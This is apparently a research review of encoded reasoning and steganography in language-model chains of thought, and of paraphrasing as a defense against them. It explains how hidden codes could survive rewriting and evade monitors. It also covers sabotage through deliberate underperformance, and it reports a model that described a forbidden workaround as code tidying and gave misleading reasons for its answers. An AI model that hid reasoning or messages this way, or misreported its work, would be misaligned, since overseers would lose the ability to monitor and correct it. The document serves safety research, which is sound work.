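In the sycophancy demonstration, the coded opening for 1972 carried 4.2 bits in 66 characters, or about 63 bits per kilobyte. At 3 bits per kilobyte, encoding the same year would take 1.4 kilobytes, or about 20 sentences of 66 characters each, and Gwern's imagined 25-bit code would take more than 8 kilobytes.

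A model could therefore no longer do its hidden calculation in one polite sentence and then answer immediately. For answers of about a page, this supports Roger and Greenblatt's conclusion that paraphrasing makes encoded reasoning "mostly useless".

### Longer reasoning and repeated paraphrasing

Reasoning models in 2026 can write chains of thought many times longer than those answers, and the total number of hidden bits grows with the length of the text. In a post about their paper, Roger and Greenblatt considered a model that reads at most 100 kilobytes at a time. At 2 bits per kilobyte, it can read no more than 200 hidden bits at once. They thought this limit would prevent many attacks, such as those that require explaining a complicated software flaw, because the explanation would not fit into 200 bits. At the headline rate of 3 bits per kilobyte, the limit would be 300 bits.

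For encoded reasoning, the number of hidden bits the model can carry from one part of its reasoning to the next matters more than the total. Suppose a developer divides a 100-kilobyte chain of thought into 100 segments. After the model finishes each segment, a paraphraser rewrites it, and the model continues from the rewritten version.

The model reads its own original words until it reaches the end of a segment, so until then the paraphraser has no effect on any code in them. If a token averages four characters, a kilobyte is about 250 tokens, and a model with 96 layers could do up to 250 × 96 = 24,000 serial steps before the first rewrite. The 3-bit figure does not lower this upper limit. Roger and Greenblatt said in their post that they were not directly tackling hidden codes within a short chain of thought, because paraphrasing only a few tokens at a time looks difficult.

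Each segment can pass on 3 hidden bits, enough to pick one of eight values. The bits accumulate because the model can reread all the earlier segments. A whole number up to about a billion takes 30 bits, or ten segments, so a hidden calculation with ten such results would use up the entire chain. Keeping track of a coin, as in the experiments by Skaf and colleagues, takes only one bit per segment.

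"Mostly useless" is therefore too strong for long reasoning in general. It is accurate when each step has to pass on a large result, but not when a bit or two is enough. Shorter segments would reduce both the hidden work a model can do before a rewrite and the number of bits it can pass on afterwards.

Reliability is a stronger argument for Roger and Greenblatt's position. If a code delivers 30 bits in one attempt out of ten, and a calculation needs ten results in a row, the chance that all ten arrive is one in ten billion. To pass on 2.5 bits reliably, the model would have to spread each message over more text, with enough repetition to correct the errors. That code would be more elaborate than any of the six schemes, and a model would have to learn it under the pressures that made even a two-letter code hard to find.

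The number of hidden bits that is unsafe also depends on the threat. Roger and Greenblatt suggest that a developer could train models to do dangerous research openly while exchanging as few bits as possible, then keep the hidden channel below the minimum the models needed. In their example, several copies of a model exchange a million bits over three days and fail to find a way to break into a secure system. If the defenses would allow only a million hidden bits in a year, the developer has some reason for confidence. The method does not help with every threat, because a single bit may be enough to tell other copies of a model when to act.

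### Why the bound could be too high or too low

The schemes had several advantages that a model would lack. Their programs could take many serial steps, and the encoder and decoder had agreed on the scheme and its settings beforehand. The schemes could also draw on hundreds of hours of human experimentation, whereas developers could keep the most useful research out of a model's training data. Finally, the encoder was given its message, while a model hiding its reasoning has to do the reasoning as well as conceal it. For these reasons, Roger and Greenblatt thought their figure might overestimate what a model could do. Frontier models' later failure in the *NEST* tests also suggests this.

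On the other hand, long reinforcement learning might produce codes that depend on regularities in language that people haven't noticed. Roger and Greenblatt's schemes were simple, and they expected that fine-tuning a model to hide as many bits as possible could do better. Code and scientific papers might also be harder to paraphrase than the two sets of questions they used. GPT-3.5-Turbo was one generation behind GPT-4, and if the strongest model that a developer trusts not to pass on hidden messages falls much further behind, it may be unable to reword the text without spoiling it.

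In principle, developers could keep the bound up to date by having the strongest models design the schemes. Roger and Greenblatt doubt this would work with a misaligned model, which might hide information in its ordinary work but avoid showing the skill when asked to design a scheme.

The original experiments measured the best performance of six schemes from 2023 against one untrained paraphraser. The result is an upper bound for a model that is worse at hiding information than those schemes. Determining whether a given model in 2026 meets that condition would require new experiments.

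### Measuring how much the hidden information helps

Measuring capacity also requires the experimenter to know the hidden message. An overseer reading a real chain of thought doesn't know whether it contains a hidden message, or what the message might be. The traditional approach is to compare the text with a reference distribution, a large sample of text without hidden messages.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that this approach is circular for chains of thought, because the overseer would already have to know which chains are clean to collect a clean sample. Normal reasoning also varies from one model to another. Even a perfect sample would not reveal a code that leaves the statistics of the text unchanged.

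Their alternative is to measure what readers can do with the text. The receiver is a model that may know the code. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt a task with a known answer, first without the text and then with it. The steganographic gap is

gap = (receiver's gain) − (sentinel's gain)

In the earlier illustrative example, the receiver gains 70 percentage points and the sentinel gains 30, so the gap is 40. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalized gap of 0.57, which means the sentinel could not use 57% of the help the text gave the receiver.

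For encoded reasoning, the receiver is the model that wrote the chain of thought. Anwar and colleagues give the chain back to it with the question and tell it to answer immediately, so that it can't redo the reasoning. The sentinel gets the same instructions.

The researchers tested the measure on codes they had planted. In one experiment, they trained three versions of a model on the coin-flip task: one with no codewords, one with two and one with four. When the four-codeword version was the receiver and the version without codewords was the sentinel, the normalized gap was 0.92. It fell to 0.29 with the two-codeword version as the sentinel, and to about zero when the receiver and sentinel were the same model. In another experiment, a sentinel that had longer to think about the text worked out the codewords more often, and the gap shrank.

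In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned to reason in a cipher while it wrote programs with a secret backdoor. Both readers had to recover the input that triggers the backdoor. The gap between them grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. This is a more realistic use of the measure because the overseer asks about the danger itself rather than the programming problem.

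In a test on loan applications, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize each application and then decide on it from the summary alone. The correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality. Training penalized any mention of nationality, so the model learned to convey it through tone. The base model, acting as the sentinel, predicted the decision from the summary as well as the trained model did, with 88% accuracy. The gap was not positive, so the measure leaves out the slanted tone. Anwar and colleagues do not count it as steganography, since any capable reader could use it.

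### How one bit can matter

Even a code with low capacity can produce a large gap between the receiver and the sentinel. In another loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues taught a model six ways of hiding one bit, the applicant's nationality, in a summary. Financial details alone predict the correct decision about 70% of the time. With the hidden bit, the receiver was right every time, while a sentinel trained on ordinary summaries scored between 48% and 74%.

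The researchers then applied two paraphrasers to 1,000 summaries for each code. The milder one reduced accuracy to chance for only one of the six codes. With the more aggressive one, accuracy fell to between 38% and 74% for the four codes based on formatting or wording. It remained at 95% and 100% for the two based on meaning, such as whether the summary presented the same facts favorably or unfavorably.

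This is compatible with Roger and Greenblatt's result. A one-bit code that works 95% of the time has a capacity of about 0.7 bits by their formula, well under 2 bits per answer, yet it raised the receiver's accuracy from about 70% to 95%. A large code that carried only a serial number would have a high capacity but no gap on the same task.

The gap depends heavily on the sentinel. One of the six codes gave an apparent gap of 52 points, partly because the sentinel was used to short lists and misread the code's long, cautious summaries. When the researchers told the sentinel to rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would reduce the gap to about 35 points. An overseer who attributes a sentinel's poor reading to its not knowing the code will infer hidden messages that aren't there. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several sentinels, since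 a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a hidden code.

The opposite error occurs if the receiver deliberately does badly on the test or the overseer chooses the wrong task. One experiment used a cipher that scrambled words but left numbers alone. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to give the math answer, but rose sharply when the task was to say whether the text mentioned being under evaluation.

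They also prove that some hidden messages produce no gap in a test but would still work later. Suppose the hidden bit records whether the right answer matches some other fact that is equally likely to be true or false. Without that fact, a receiver can decode the bit but learns nothing about the answer. If the receiver learns the fact only after deployment, it can combine the two to recover the answer. Anwar and colleagues therefore advise auditors to reproduce deployment conditions as closely as they can, which is difficult for a model that can browse the web or use other tools.

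## Paraphrasing as a defense: its costs and limits

The 3-bit figure describes how much hidden information survives when a paraphraser rewrites a finished answer. To stop encoded reasoning, the paraphraser has to rewrite the text while the model is still working on the problem, because that is when the model would use its hidden results.

### How the paraphraser would run

Roger and Greenblatt propose paraphrasing a long chain of thought at several points as it is written. After each stretch, a weaker model rewords the text, and the stronger model continues from the new wording. The developer trusts the weaker model not to pass on a code.

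A transformer keeps the internal states it computed for earlier tokens and uses them to generate later ones. If the developer replaced the words but kept those states, later steps could still draw on the original text. The stronger model therefore has to process the paraphrase from scratch. This takes much less time than generating it would, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

For the defense to work, the paraphraser's choice of words must not depend on the hidden message:

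P(rewrite | meaning, message) = P(rewrite | meaning)

If a paraphrase depended only on the visible meaning of the original text, a decoder could learn nothing from it beyond that meaning. But a paraphraser may leave a phrase unchanged because it already reads well, and any code in that phrase then survives, even if the paraphraser can't decode it.

The plain paraphraser has to keep everything the text states, while the context-aware one can drop whatever is irrelevant to the question. This removes more hidden information, but it could also remove something a monitor needs to see. For example, a model working on a program might remark that the tests wouldn't catch a certain shortcut, and a paraphraser that keeps only what helps with the programming problem could delete that remark. A developer who uses the context-aware version should therefore let the monitor read the original text too.

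### What it cost in 2023

The loss of quality depended on the kind of text. On AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions, paraphrasing reduced the measured quality of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 8%, even when the answers contained no hidden message. On the AQUA-RAT math questions, the loss was very small compared with the gap in quality between the two models. A math solution depends on a few insights that a paraphraser can restate, whereas much of the appeal of an open-ended answer may come from its wording.

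Roger and Greenblatt expected the loss from paraphrasing to be negligible where a strong model is useful mainly for its legible insights, as is often the case in programming, planning, mathematics, medicine and law. They expected it to matter for poetry, or for requests to make a text clearer. A developer can reduce the loss by paraphrasing the reasoning but not the final answer, provided that no later step reads the answer.

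Using GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4 added only about 5% to the price at OpenAI's rates of October 2023. The delay was more serious. GPT-3.5-Turbo was only about twice as fast as GPT-4, so a response that took GPT-4 a minute took another half-minute to paraphrase, an increase of 50%. In general, for a rewrite as long as the original,

added delay = speed of the stronger model ÷ speed of the paraphraser

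Those figures are for two models from 2023, and a developer would have to recalculate them for any current pair. The formula shows why a cheap paraphraser can still be slow. If it writes no faster than the stronger model, the wait doubles, because the stronger model can't continue until it has the rewrite.

Splitting the reasoning into chunks and paraphrasing them in parallel would shorten the wait, but it could reduce quality. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) trained models on paraphrased reasoning and found that they did worse when the paraphraser had worked on separate chunks. The drop was largest for small models. The chunked version also used a different prompt and skipped a length filter, so the chunking may not explain the whole difference.

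The researchers also tried paraphrasing each paragraph while the model was still reasoning, which is closer to how the defense would run. This seemed to distract the model. Even without paraphrasing, asking it to break its thoughts into blocks lowered its accuracy on math problems by 7%. Anthropic describes this work as exploratory, and a model might get used to the interruptions with training. But Roger and Greenblatt estimated the harm from paraphrasing using finished answers, so their estimates leave out any harm from interrupting the reasoning.

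### Whether the paraphraser was solving the problem again

A context-aware paraphraser sees the question, so it could write its own solution instead of paraphrasing the text it receives. That would remove every hidden bit, but also everything the stronger model had contributed. If GPT-3.5 did this when paraphrasing GPT-4, the developer would be paying for GPT-4 but receiving GPT-3.5's solutions.

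Roger and Greenblatt tested this on the math questions. They compared the paraphrases with four simpler ways of discarding GPT-4's wording:

- They removed the reasoning and kept only GPT-4's final answer.
- They put the same stock reasoning in front of every final answer.
- They had GPT-3.5-Turbo solve the problem itself, then replaced its final answer with GPT-4's.
- They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the final answer as a hint and had it write new reasoning.

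All four did worse than context-aware paraphrasing, which kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo. The most informative comparison is with the hint, where GPT-3.5-Turbo had the question and GPT-4's answer and lacked only GPT-4's reasoning. Its solutions were still worse, so the paraphraser must have been using that reasoning.

The other comparisons were easier to win because the score measured reasoning quality, so an answer with no reasoning was bound to do badly. GPT-4 was also the judge, and it may have favored arguments that resembled its own. The experiment therefore shows that paraphrasing preserved reasoning that GPT-4 rated highly, but not how well a stronger model could have continued from the paraphrased reasoning on a problem too hard for the paraphraser.

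### Text that a weaker model can't safely change

In one of the two kinds of failure Roger and Greenblatt expected, the paraphraser understands the text perfectly but can't produce a substitute. When a model illustrates an abstract idea with an unusual example, the choice of example may carry hidden information. To remove it, the paraphraser would have to think of a different example that works equally well, and it may not be able to.

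Their more extreme case is a large prime number for use in encryption. The paraphraser may be unable to generate a replacement, even if it flags the number as a possible hidden message. Roughly 2¹⁰¹³ primes are 1,024 bits long, so a free choice among them can hide about 1,000 bits. At 3 bits per kilobyte, paraphrased prose would have to run to about 340 kilobytes to hide as much.

In other cases the paraphraser can't analyze the text well enough to alter it safely. Two consecutive function calls in a program may be interchangeable, or the second may depend on something the first has changed, and telling which can take deep knowledge of the whole program. If five calls can safely run in any order, there are 120 possible orders, enough to encode 6.9 bits. Leaving the order alone preserves any message hidden in it, but changing it without checking every dependency will sooner or later break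 a program.

Code may offer many arbitrary choices. Schulz and colleagues' models learned to hide calculations most easily in text full of such choices, and the researchers note that AI agents' transcripts contain plenty of them, such as variable names.

Roger and Greenblatt propose discouraging text that is hard to paraphrase. An evaluator could mark a model down for choosing an obscure example when a standard one would do, or for using a prime that doesn't come from a common cryptographic library. Coding standards could set the order of function calls where the program allows more than one. Cryptographers similarly build "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers" from familiar constants such as pi, to avoid suspicion that they chose the values for a hidden purpose.

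The experiments used a more general check for suspicious answers. A language model read each question and answer, rated how suspicious the answer looked, and penalized answers rated above a threshold. This kind of check can catch, for instance, a number with far too many digits, which a paraphraser might keep because the extra digits could matter.

Applying the penalty during training is a form of process supervision, which is in tension with the case for leaving the chain of thought alone. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) warns that penalizing everything suspicious or incomprehensible might itself drive a model towards steganography, since innocuous text escapes the penalty. A developer could instead use the check only after training, to block an answer or send it to a person. That puts less direct pressure on the model, but it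 doesn't make the model's text easier to paraphrase.

### Too weak to use the code, strong enough to keep the work

The defense depends on finding a paraphraser that is too weak to decode a hidden message and carry it over, yet strong enough to preserve the reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt thought such a model could exist because rewording a solution is often easier than producing one. For example, a student may be able to restate a proof they could not have found.

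Paraphrasing can preserve most of the useful content of a model's reasoning. Results with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 support this for math problems of moderate difficulty, as does an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the reasoning of an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model trained on the rewrites was nearly as accurate as one trained on the originals. In both cases, the paraphraser was almost as capable as the model whose reasoning it rewrote. Still, about one in ten of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rewrites were at least 25% longer or shorter than the original, and the researchers removed those from the main comparison.

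Neither experiment shows what happens across the wider gap that Roger and Greenblatt worried about. With such a gap, a developer might notice a fall in performance but could not easily tell whether the paraphraser had removed a code the model was relying on or garbled an argument it didn't follow.

A paraphraser can also distort plain facts. *Despite Instructions* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents learned to signal to each other covertly while a paraphraser rewrote some of their messages. In 45 of 160 rewrites, the paraphraser described logs that were available or awaiting review as under active review. Such an error would matter in a chain of thought, where the model continues from the rewritten text as if it were its own earlier conclusion.

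The *NEST* tests suggest that frontier models still can't sustain a calculation inside innocuous text, so a developer may not need to use a paraphraser that is several generations old. But failure at encoded reasoning is weak evidence that a model would make a safe paraphraser, because a paraphraser can pass on a hidden message without calculating anything, and models learn to hide a message they have been given much more easily than they learn to hide a calculation.

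Using a weaker model as the paraphraser also doesn't guarantee that it hasn't learned the code. If a code had spread from model to model in the way Gwern described, an older model might reproduce it automatically when paraphrasing.

The forum commenter abramdemski says the paraphraser must know many ways to convey the same meaning, so that it randomizes any pattern people can't read, and that its input must not be able to steer it. Both requirements favor a capable model, which conflicts with the advice to use a weak one. A developer could look for a compromise by trying paraphrasers of increasing strength and measuring how much quality each preserves and how many planted bits it lets through. If the model being paraphrased is sufficiently advanced, there may be no paraphraser that does well on both.

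### Misleading reasoning survives a faithful paraphrase

Paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning, so if a model gives a false reason for its decision, a good paraphrase gives the same false reason in other words. Roger and Greenblatt say that their method does not make a model's text more faithful. When paraphrasing succeeds, it stops the model from using the hidden message but doesn't reveal the message to the overseer.

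A model could sabotage safety research by repeatedly trying sensible ideas that it predicts will fail, then accurately reporting that it has made little progress. Paraphrasing its reasoning would not prevent this, because the wording contains no hidden message. Paraphrasing also doesn't correct a slanted selection of facts, as in the loan summaries whose tone conveyed an applicant's nationality.

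However, a paraphraser can disrupt sabotage that the model has to work out over many steps, for instance by inventing a security flaw, testing whether a reviewer would spot it, and revising it. The intermediate results have to pass through the text, which the paraphraser rewrites.

Some critics doubt that paraphrasing would disrupt hidden codes for long. They argue that a model whose reasoning is constantly reworded will learn to ignore phrasing and could then attach hidden meanings to ideas instead. If the idea of writing a test always accompanies the idea of weakening it, rewording will not separate the two. Defenders of paraphrasing answer that such a code is much harder to use, because the model would need a chain of ideas that makes sense both as honest work and, read differently, as sabotage. It could match the two chains step by step if it already had both, but it is still using its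 reasoning to work them out.

Researchers have since shown that codes of this kind can exist. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) describes a scheme that carries information in the ideas of a chain of thought, and reports that it withstood paraphrasing across several models and subjects while the reasoning largely led to the same answers. In the earlier loan experiment, the two codes based on meaning also survived even an aggressive paraphraser. But researchers supplied the code in both cases, so the defenders' point that a model would find it hard to discover such a code and reason in it still holds.

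### Putting the paraphraser into training

Roger and Greenblatt imagined adding the paraphraser after the stronger model had been trained. Others have proposed using it during training, so that the model is never rewarded for a code that doesn't survive rewriting. In the version Schulz reviews, a separate model with fixed weights rewrites the chain of thought before the trained model continues or answers. If the trained model drifts into a private language, the rewrite loses content and the answers get worse. Training therefore favors language that the paraphraser can reword without losing content.

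Suppose a message in a hidden code survives paraphrasing in a fraction s of attempts and is useless otherwise. The expected gain from the code falls to s times its original value, while the KL penalty for writing it stays the same. In the earlier one-bit example, the code raised reward by 0.26 with a divergence of 0.69 nats. At a penalty weight of 0.2, the penalty is about 0.14, so the code gives a net benefit only if s exceeds 0.14 ÷ 0.26, or about 53%. A paraphraser that scrambles the message half the time would be enough to remove the incentive.

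By the same arithmetic, a code that survives 95% of rewrites keeps nearly all of its value, so training with a paraphraser selects for robust codes over fragile ones. Schulz cites *Hidden in Plain Text*, which trained two models to communicate past a paraphraser and found that they could with enough optimization pressure.

*Despite Instructions* reports a similar pattern in agents that learned from experience within a session, with no change to their weights. When paraphrasing began after the agents had settled on their signals, the receiving agent's correct decisions fell from 158 to 72 out of 160. Part of this drop may come from invalid rewrites, which counted as failures. In three games with paraphrasing throughout, the agents finished with 12, 14 and 14 correct decisions out of 16, all above chance. Three games is a small sample, and the agents were passing on facts rather than reasoning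 in code.

As a precaution, Schulz suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it only in deployment. If performance holds up, that is some evidence that the model wasn't relying on a code. If training without a paraphraser does produce a code, he proposes training with one paraphraser and deploying with another that is as different as possible. The Anthropic result complicates the first plan, because a model that wasn't trained with interruptions may do worse even if it uses no code.

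Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, suggested a more elaborate design. One network, which Schulz calls the Mind, reads the question and writes a chain of thought. A paraphraser, which stays fixed during training, produces several versions of it. A separate network, the Mask, reads the question and one of these versions, then writes the answer. Training on the quality of the answer updates both the Mind and the Mask. Because they don't share weights, pressure to make answers sound acceptable has less influence on how the Mind reasons. But the two still train together, so they could in principle settle on a code that survives paraphrasing. Schulz credits Marks and colleagues with a partial demonstration.

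In a discussion of Kokotajlo's design, abramdemski proposed rewarding reasoning that remains useful after paraphrasing, or penalizing reasoning that depends on exact phrasing. This is an unusual form of process supervision because it tests directly for dependence on wording. Rewarding a chain of thought for being understandable doesn't help against a hidden code, because the code sits in text people already understand. abramdemski also thought that splitting the reasoning from the answer made a good science experiment but not much of a safety method for deployment.

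Some training methods rewrite reasoning for other purposes. In *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement* (2025), a model edits its own reasoning to make it better organized and more accurate. This offers no protection against hidden codes, because the model can preserve any code in the text it edits.

### Whether anyone uses it

Schulz wrote in October 2025 that many techniques for preventing encoded reasoning had been proposed but few had been tested. The published work since then consists of experiments, and no AI developer appears to have reported running a paraphraser on its models' reasoning as a permanent safeguard. Anthropic paraphrased Claude's reasoning to check whether it contained a code, and *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses paraphrasing for diagnosis. A diagnostic test takes much less computation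 than a permanent defense because a developer can run it on a sample of problems, and it doesn't make users wait.

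## Whether existing models depend on the exact wording of their reasoning

A researcher can use paraphrasing to test for a hidden code without knowing what the code would look like. The researcher rewords a model's chain of thought, has the model answer from the new version, and checks whether it is less accurate than with the original. If the model had stored intermediate results in its choice of words, the rewording removes them, and the model should make more mistakes.

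Models that rely on a code do fail in this way, as the coin-flip model did when Skaf and colleagues overwrote its substitute letters.

Accuracy can fall after paraphrasing even if the reasoning contains no code, because the paraphraser may have garbled a step or written in a style that the model handles poorly. Unchanged accuracy may mean that the model has no code, that the code survived the rewording, or that the questions were so easy that the model didn't need its reasoning.

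### The 2023 experiment with reworded openings

Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran this test on a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant trained with RLHF (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, July 2023). They cited Gwern's argument that RLHF might favor a code by rewarding answers for being both correct and short. They also thought a model might learn to disguise reasoning that raters would mark down.

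The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, including ones on grade-school science, algebra word problems, logic puzzles and common misconceptions. For each question it wrote 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences each. A language model then reworded the first sentence of a chain, then the first two, and so on. After each rewording, the original model continued the chain from the reworded text and answered. The paraphraser never saw the question, which made it less likely to steer the text towards a correct answer.

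Lanham and colleagues avoided rewording whole chains because the final sentences nearly always state the answer. A model that has just read "the answer is C" will choose C whatever wording the paraphraser uses.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" plotted accuracy against the share of the reasoning that a paraphrasing model had reworded. For almost every dataset and share, accuracy stayed close to its level with the original reasoning. The paper concluded that the phrasing was unlikely to encode information responsible for the accuracy gained from reasoning.

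Most of the evidence against a code comes from AQuA, the algebra problems that Roger and Greenblatt also used, because reasoning improved accuracy much less on the other datasets. Reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on AQuA but by less than five percentage points on six others, and it lowered accuracy on the last, a text-completion task. If a code had produced a quarter of each gain, destroying it would lower accuracy by nearly four points on AQuA but by less than one on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and a difference that small is hard to see on a chart. On the three science datasets, the reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time.

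Another weakness is that the model wrote part of the chain itself. After the paraphraser reworded two sentences out of four, the model could have worked out the lost result again and encoded it in the other two. Rewording more of the chain leaves less room for this but makes the reworded text more likely to contain the answer.

### Whether extra tokens explain the gain

Paraphrasing also does not disrupt hidden computation that depends only on the number of tokens. A reworded chain has roughly as many tokens as the original, so a model that used the tokens only as extra places to compute would do just as well.

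Lanham and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps only because it gives the model extra computation. They replaced the reasoning with a row of identical ellipses, varying its length from zero to that of the longest of the 100 chains for each question. Accuracy didn't rise on any dataset and dropped slightly on two, possibly because such text was rare in the model's training data. Extra computation alone therefore did not explain why reasoning helped this model. The dots also couldn't have held a code, since they were the same for every question.

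Together, the two tests suggest that the model benefited from the meaning of its sentences. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to observe the model's internal process, and they acknowledged that there could be explanations they hadn't considered.

Kshitij Sachan's *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* (2023) extended the filler test to models from OpenAI. Sachan had each model produce meaningless text, such as the letters of the alphabet, before it answered. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 did no better with the filler. GPT-4 didn't improve on number sequences, and its results on addition and greatest common divisors were noisy. But its score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, rose by about ten percentage points, and the gain persisted with a second prompt.

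This exception surprised Sachan because filler adds parallel computation, while word problems mostly need serial steps. Filler should help more with finding a greatest common divisor, since a model could in principle check many candidates at once, but GPT-4 showed no clear benefit on that task. A commenter suggested that the filler might have helped without any hidden computation, by disrupting habits GPT-4 learned during RLHF, which had lowered its score on one calculus exam by nine points. Sachan found the idea intriguing but guessed that it was wrong.

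The 2023 null result does not hold for newer models. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) reports that filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on competition math problems that it had to answer immediately. The kind of filler seems to matter little, since lorem ipsum also brought the score to 51% in Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, which covers the same experiments.

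*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) provides more direct evidence, from the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, that models compute over filler. When the researchers moved the stored internal states at the filler positions from one problem to another, the models' answers switched too. The researchers could also partly follow the computation by looking inside the network, so an overseer may still be able to monitor reasoning that leaves no trace in the text.

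If paraphrasing a current model's reasoning doesn't change its accuracy, the model may be doing some of its computation at the token positions regardless of which words fill them. The reasoning would then be unfaithful but not encoded.

### Training a reasoning model on paraphrases

The model that Lanham and colleagues studied wrote a few sentences of reasoning when prompted. Reasoning models write much longer chains, which reinforcement learning has shaped, so those chains are more likely to contain a code. In 2025, Fabien Roger at Anthropic looked for one in an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

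Rewording the text while the model was still thinking seemed to distract it, so Roger instead compared models trained on original and paraphrased reasoning. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on math problems. He then trained one copy of the base model, the version from before reinforcement learning, on the originals and another on the paraphrases. At test time, each copy wrote its own reasoning from start to finish. If the original wording had encoded results needed for the reasoning, the copy trained on paraphrases would have learned to write without them and should have solved fewer problems.

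The two copies had almost the same accuracy on 1,500 attempts at problems from MATH, a standard benchmark. Reasoning improved accuracy on MATH by more than 50 percentage points, so the effect of a hidden code would have been easier to detect there than on most of the 2023 datasets. Roger also trained models to answer with no reasoning, or after counting from 1 to 3,000. Both did poorly, so extra token positions alone could not explain the gain.

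Another experiment gave less clear results. Roger deleted words at random, which should damage a fragile code, and trained a smaller base model on the remaining text. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it a lot. But accuracy fell by about the same amount whether the words were deleted from the originals or the paraphrases, and a base model has trouble imitating text with missing words anyway.

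In the discussion under his post, Roger estimated how much a code could have contributed. He was confident that paraphrasing had broken at least 20% of any link between the wording and later steps. If accuracy falls in proportion to the share of the code that paraphrasing destroys, then

contribution of the code ≤ accuracy gap ÷ share destroyed

His upper limit was about 7 percentage points, which is small beside a total gain of more than 50. It implies a measured gap of about 1.4 points (1.4 ÷ 0.2 = 7). He said a gap of 5 points in a future model would concern him very much, since by the same calculation a code could then account for up to 25 points, or about half the gain.

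The limit is approximate. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about one point, although using the same questions for both copies makes the comparison somewhat more precise. If the true gap were 3 points, the limit would rise to 15. A code with built-in repetition could also lose a fifth of its signals and still carry its whole message. Roger called the argument a rough sketch and noted that a small amount of visible reasoning might produce most of the gain, in which case more of the rest would be hidden than the figures suggest.

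Roger noted in a footnote that a code might have helped the original model discover good methods during reinforcement learning, and that a new model could then learn those methods from plain text. The paraphrase test would then show no loss in performance even though the original model had used a code. Roger thought this would be surprising, because the code would have to be useful for learning but unnecessary afterwards.

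### Codes and situations that the test would miss

One commenter questioned whether paraphrasing had removed the signals at all. Suppose a model writes a numbered list when an equation comes next and a bulleted list otherwise. A paraphraser that consistently swaps the two styles changes every list but preserves the signal, and a model trained on the paraphrases could learn the swapped version. To remove the signal, the paraphraser has to use one style throughout or choose between them at random. Roger had told his paraphraser to follow standard formatting rules and had sampled its wording with some randomness, and he judged from the results that it had both standardized and randomized the text a fair amount. He agreed that nobody knew exactly how much structure had survived.

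Another commenter suspected that the paraphraser, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, might have learned the same code and kept it in the paraphrased text. Roger would have been very surprised by this but wanted to see the test repeated with other paraphrasers.

Anthropic used the method again in 2026 to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6. Anwar and colleagues argue that the method depends on the brittle assumption that paraphrasing removes the code. If the paraphrases still contain the code, as they did for the codes based on meaning in the loan experiment, both copies of the base model can learn it, and their scores will match even though the original model was using a code. Roger was also more worried about codes based on meaning than codes in the wording, though he guessed that current models use both equally little.

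The choice of task also limits the results. Roger used math because it is one of the few areas where written reasoning helps a great deal, and because companies do so much reinforcement learning on it. If models developed codes merely because English is long-winded, math training would be a likely place for it to happen. His result is therefore evidence against Gwern's idea that pressure for brevity is enough to produce codes, at least under the mild length control that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had. It is much weaker evidence about models that have something to conceal, since nobody penalizes a model for openly working through a geometry problem. Roger agreed that a model trained against a strong monitor would be more interesting to study.

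Asking models to reason covertly tests this ability without needing a paraphraser that removes the code. In the *NEST* tests of 2026, models could not reason covertly on math problems, though the best could sometimes keep a simple count.

### Why GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that monitors can learn less from Astra's chain of thought than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. This is the most significant recent change in a deployed model, but it doesn't appear to involve a code. OpenAI had seen no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

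OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the difference between the models mostly to Astra writing less. Astra's chains are shorter, more of them are empty or nearly empty, and they often omit the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the difference disappeared, particularly among longer chains.

Astra also has less need to write out its reasoning, and a paraphraser can't change reasoning that isn't written down. The UK AI Security Institute tested how hard a competition math problem each model could solve without any written reasoning. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

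Some of Astra's written reasoning is misleading. In one test, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical reason. In a programming test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code tidying, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often said it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't treat this wording as proof of deliberate obfuscation. A paraphrase would preserve both the medical reason and the misleading description of the workaround, so checking for a drop in the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

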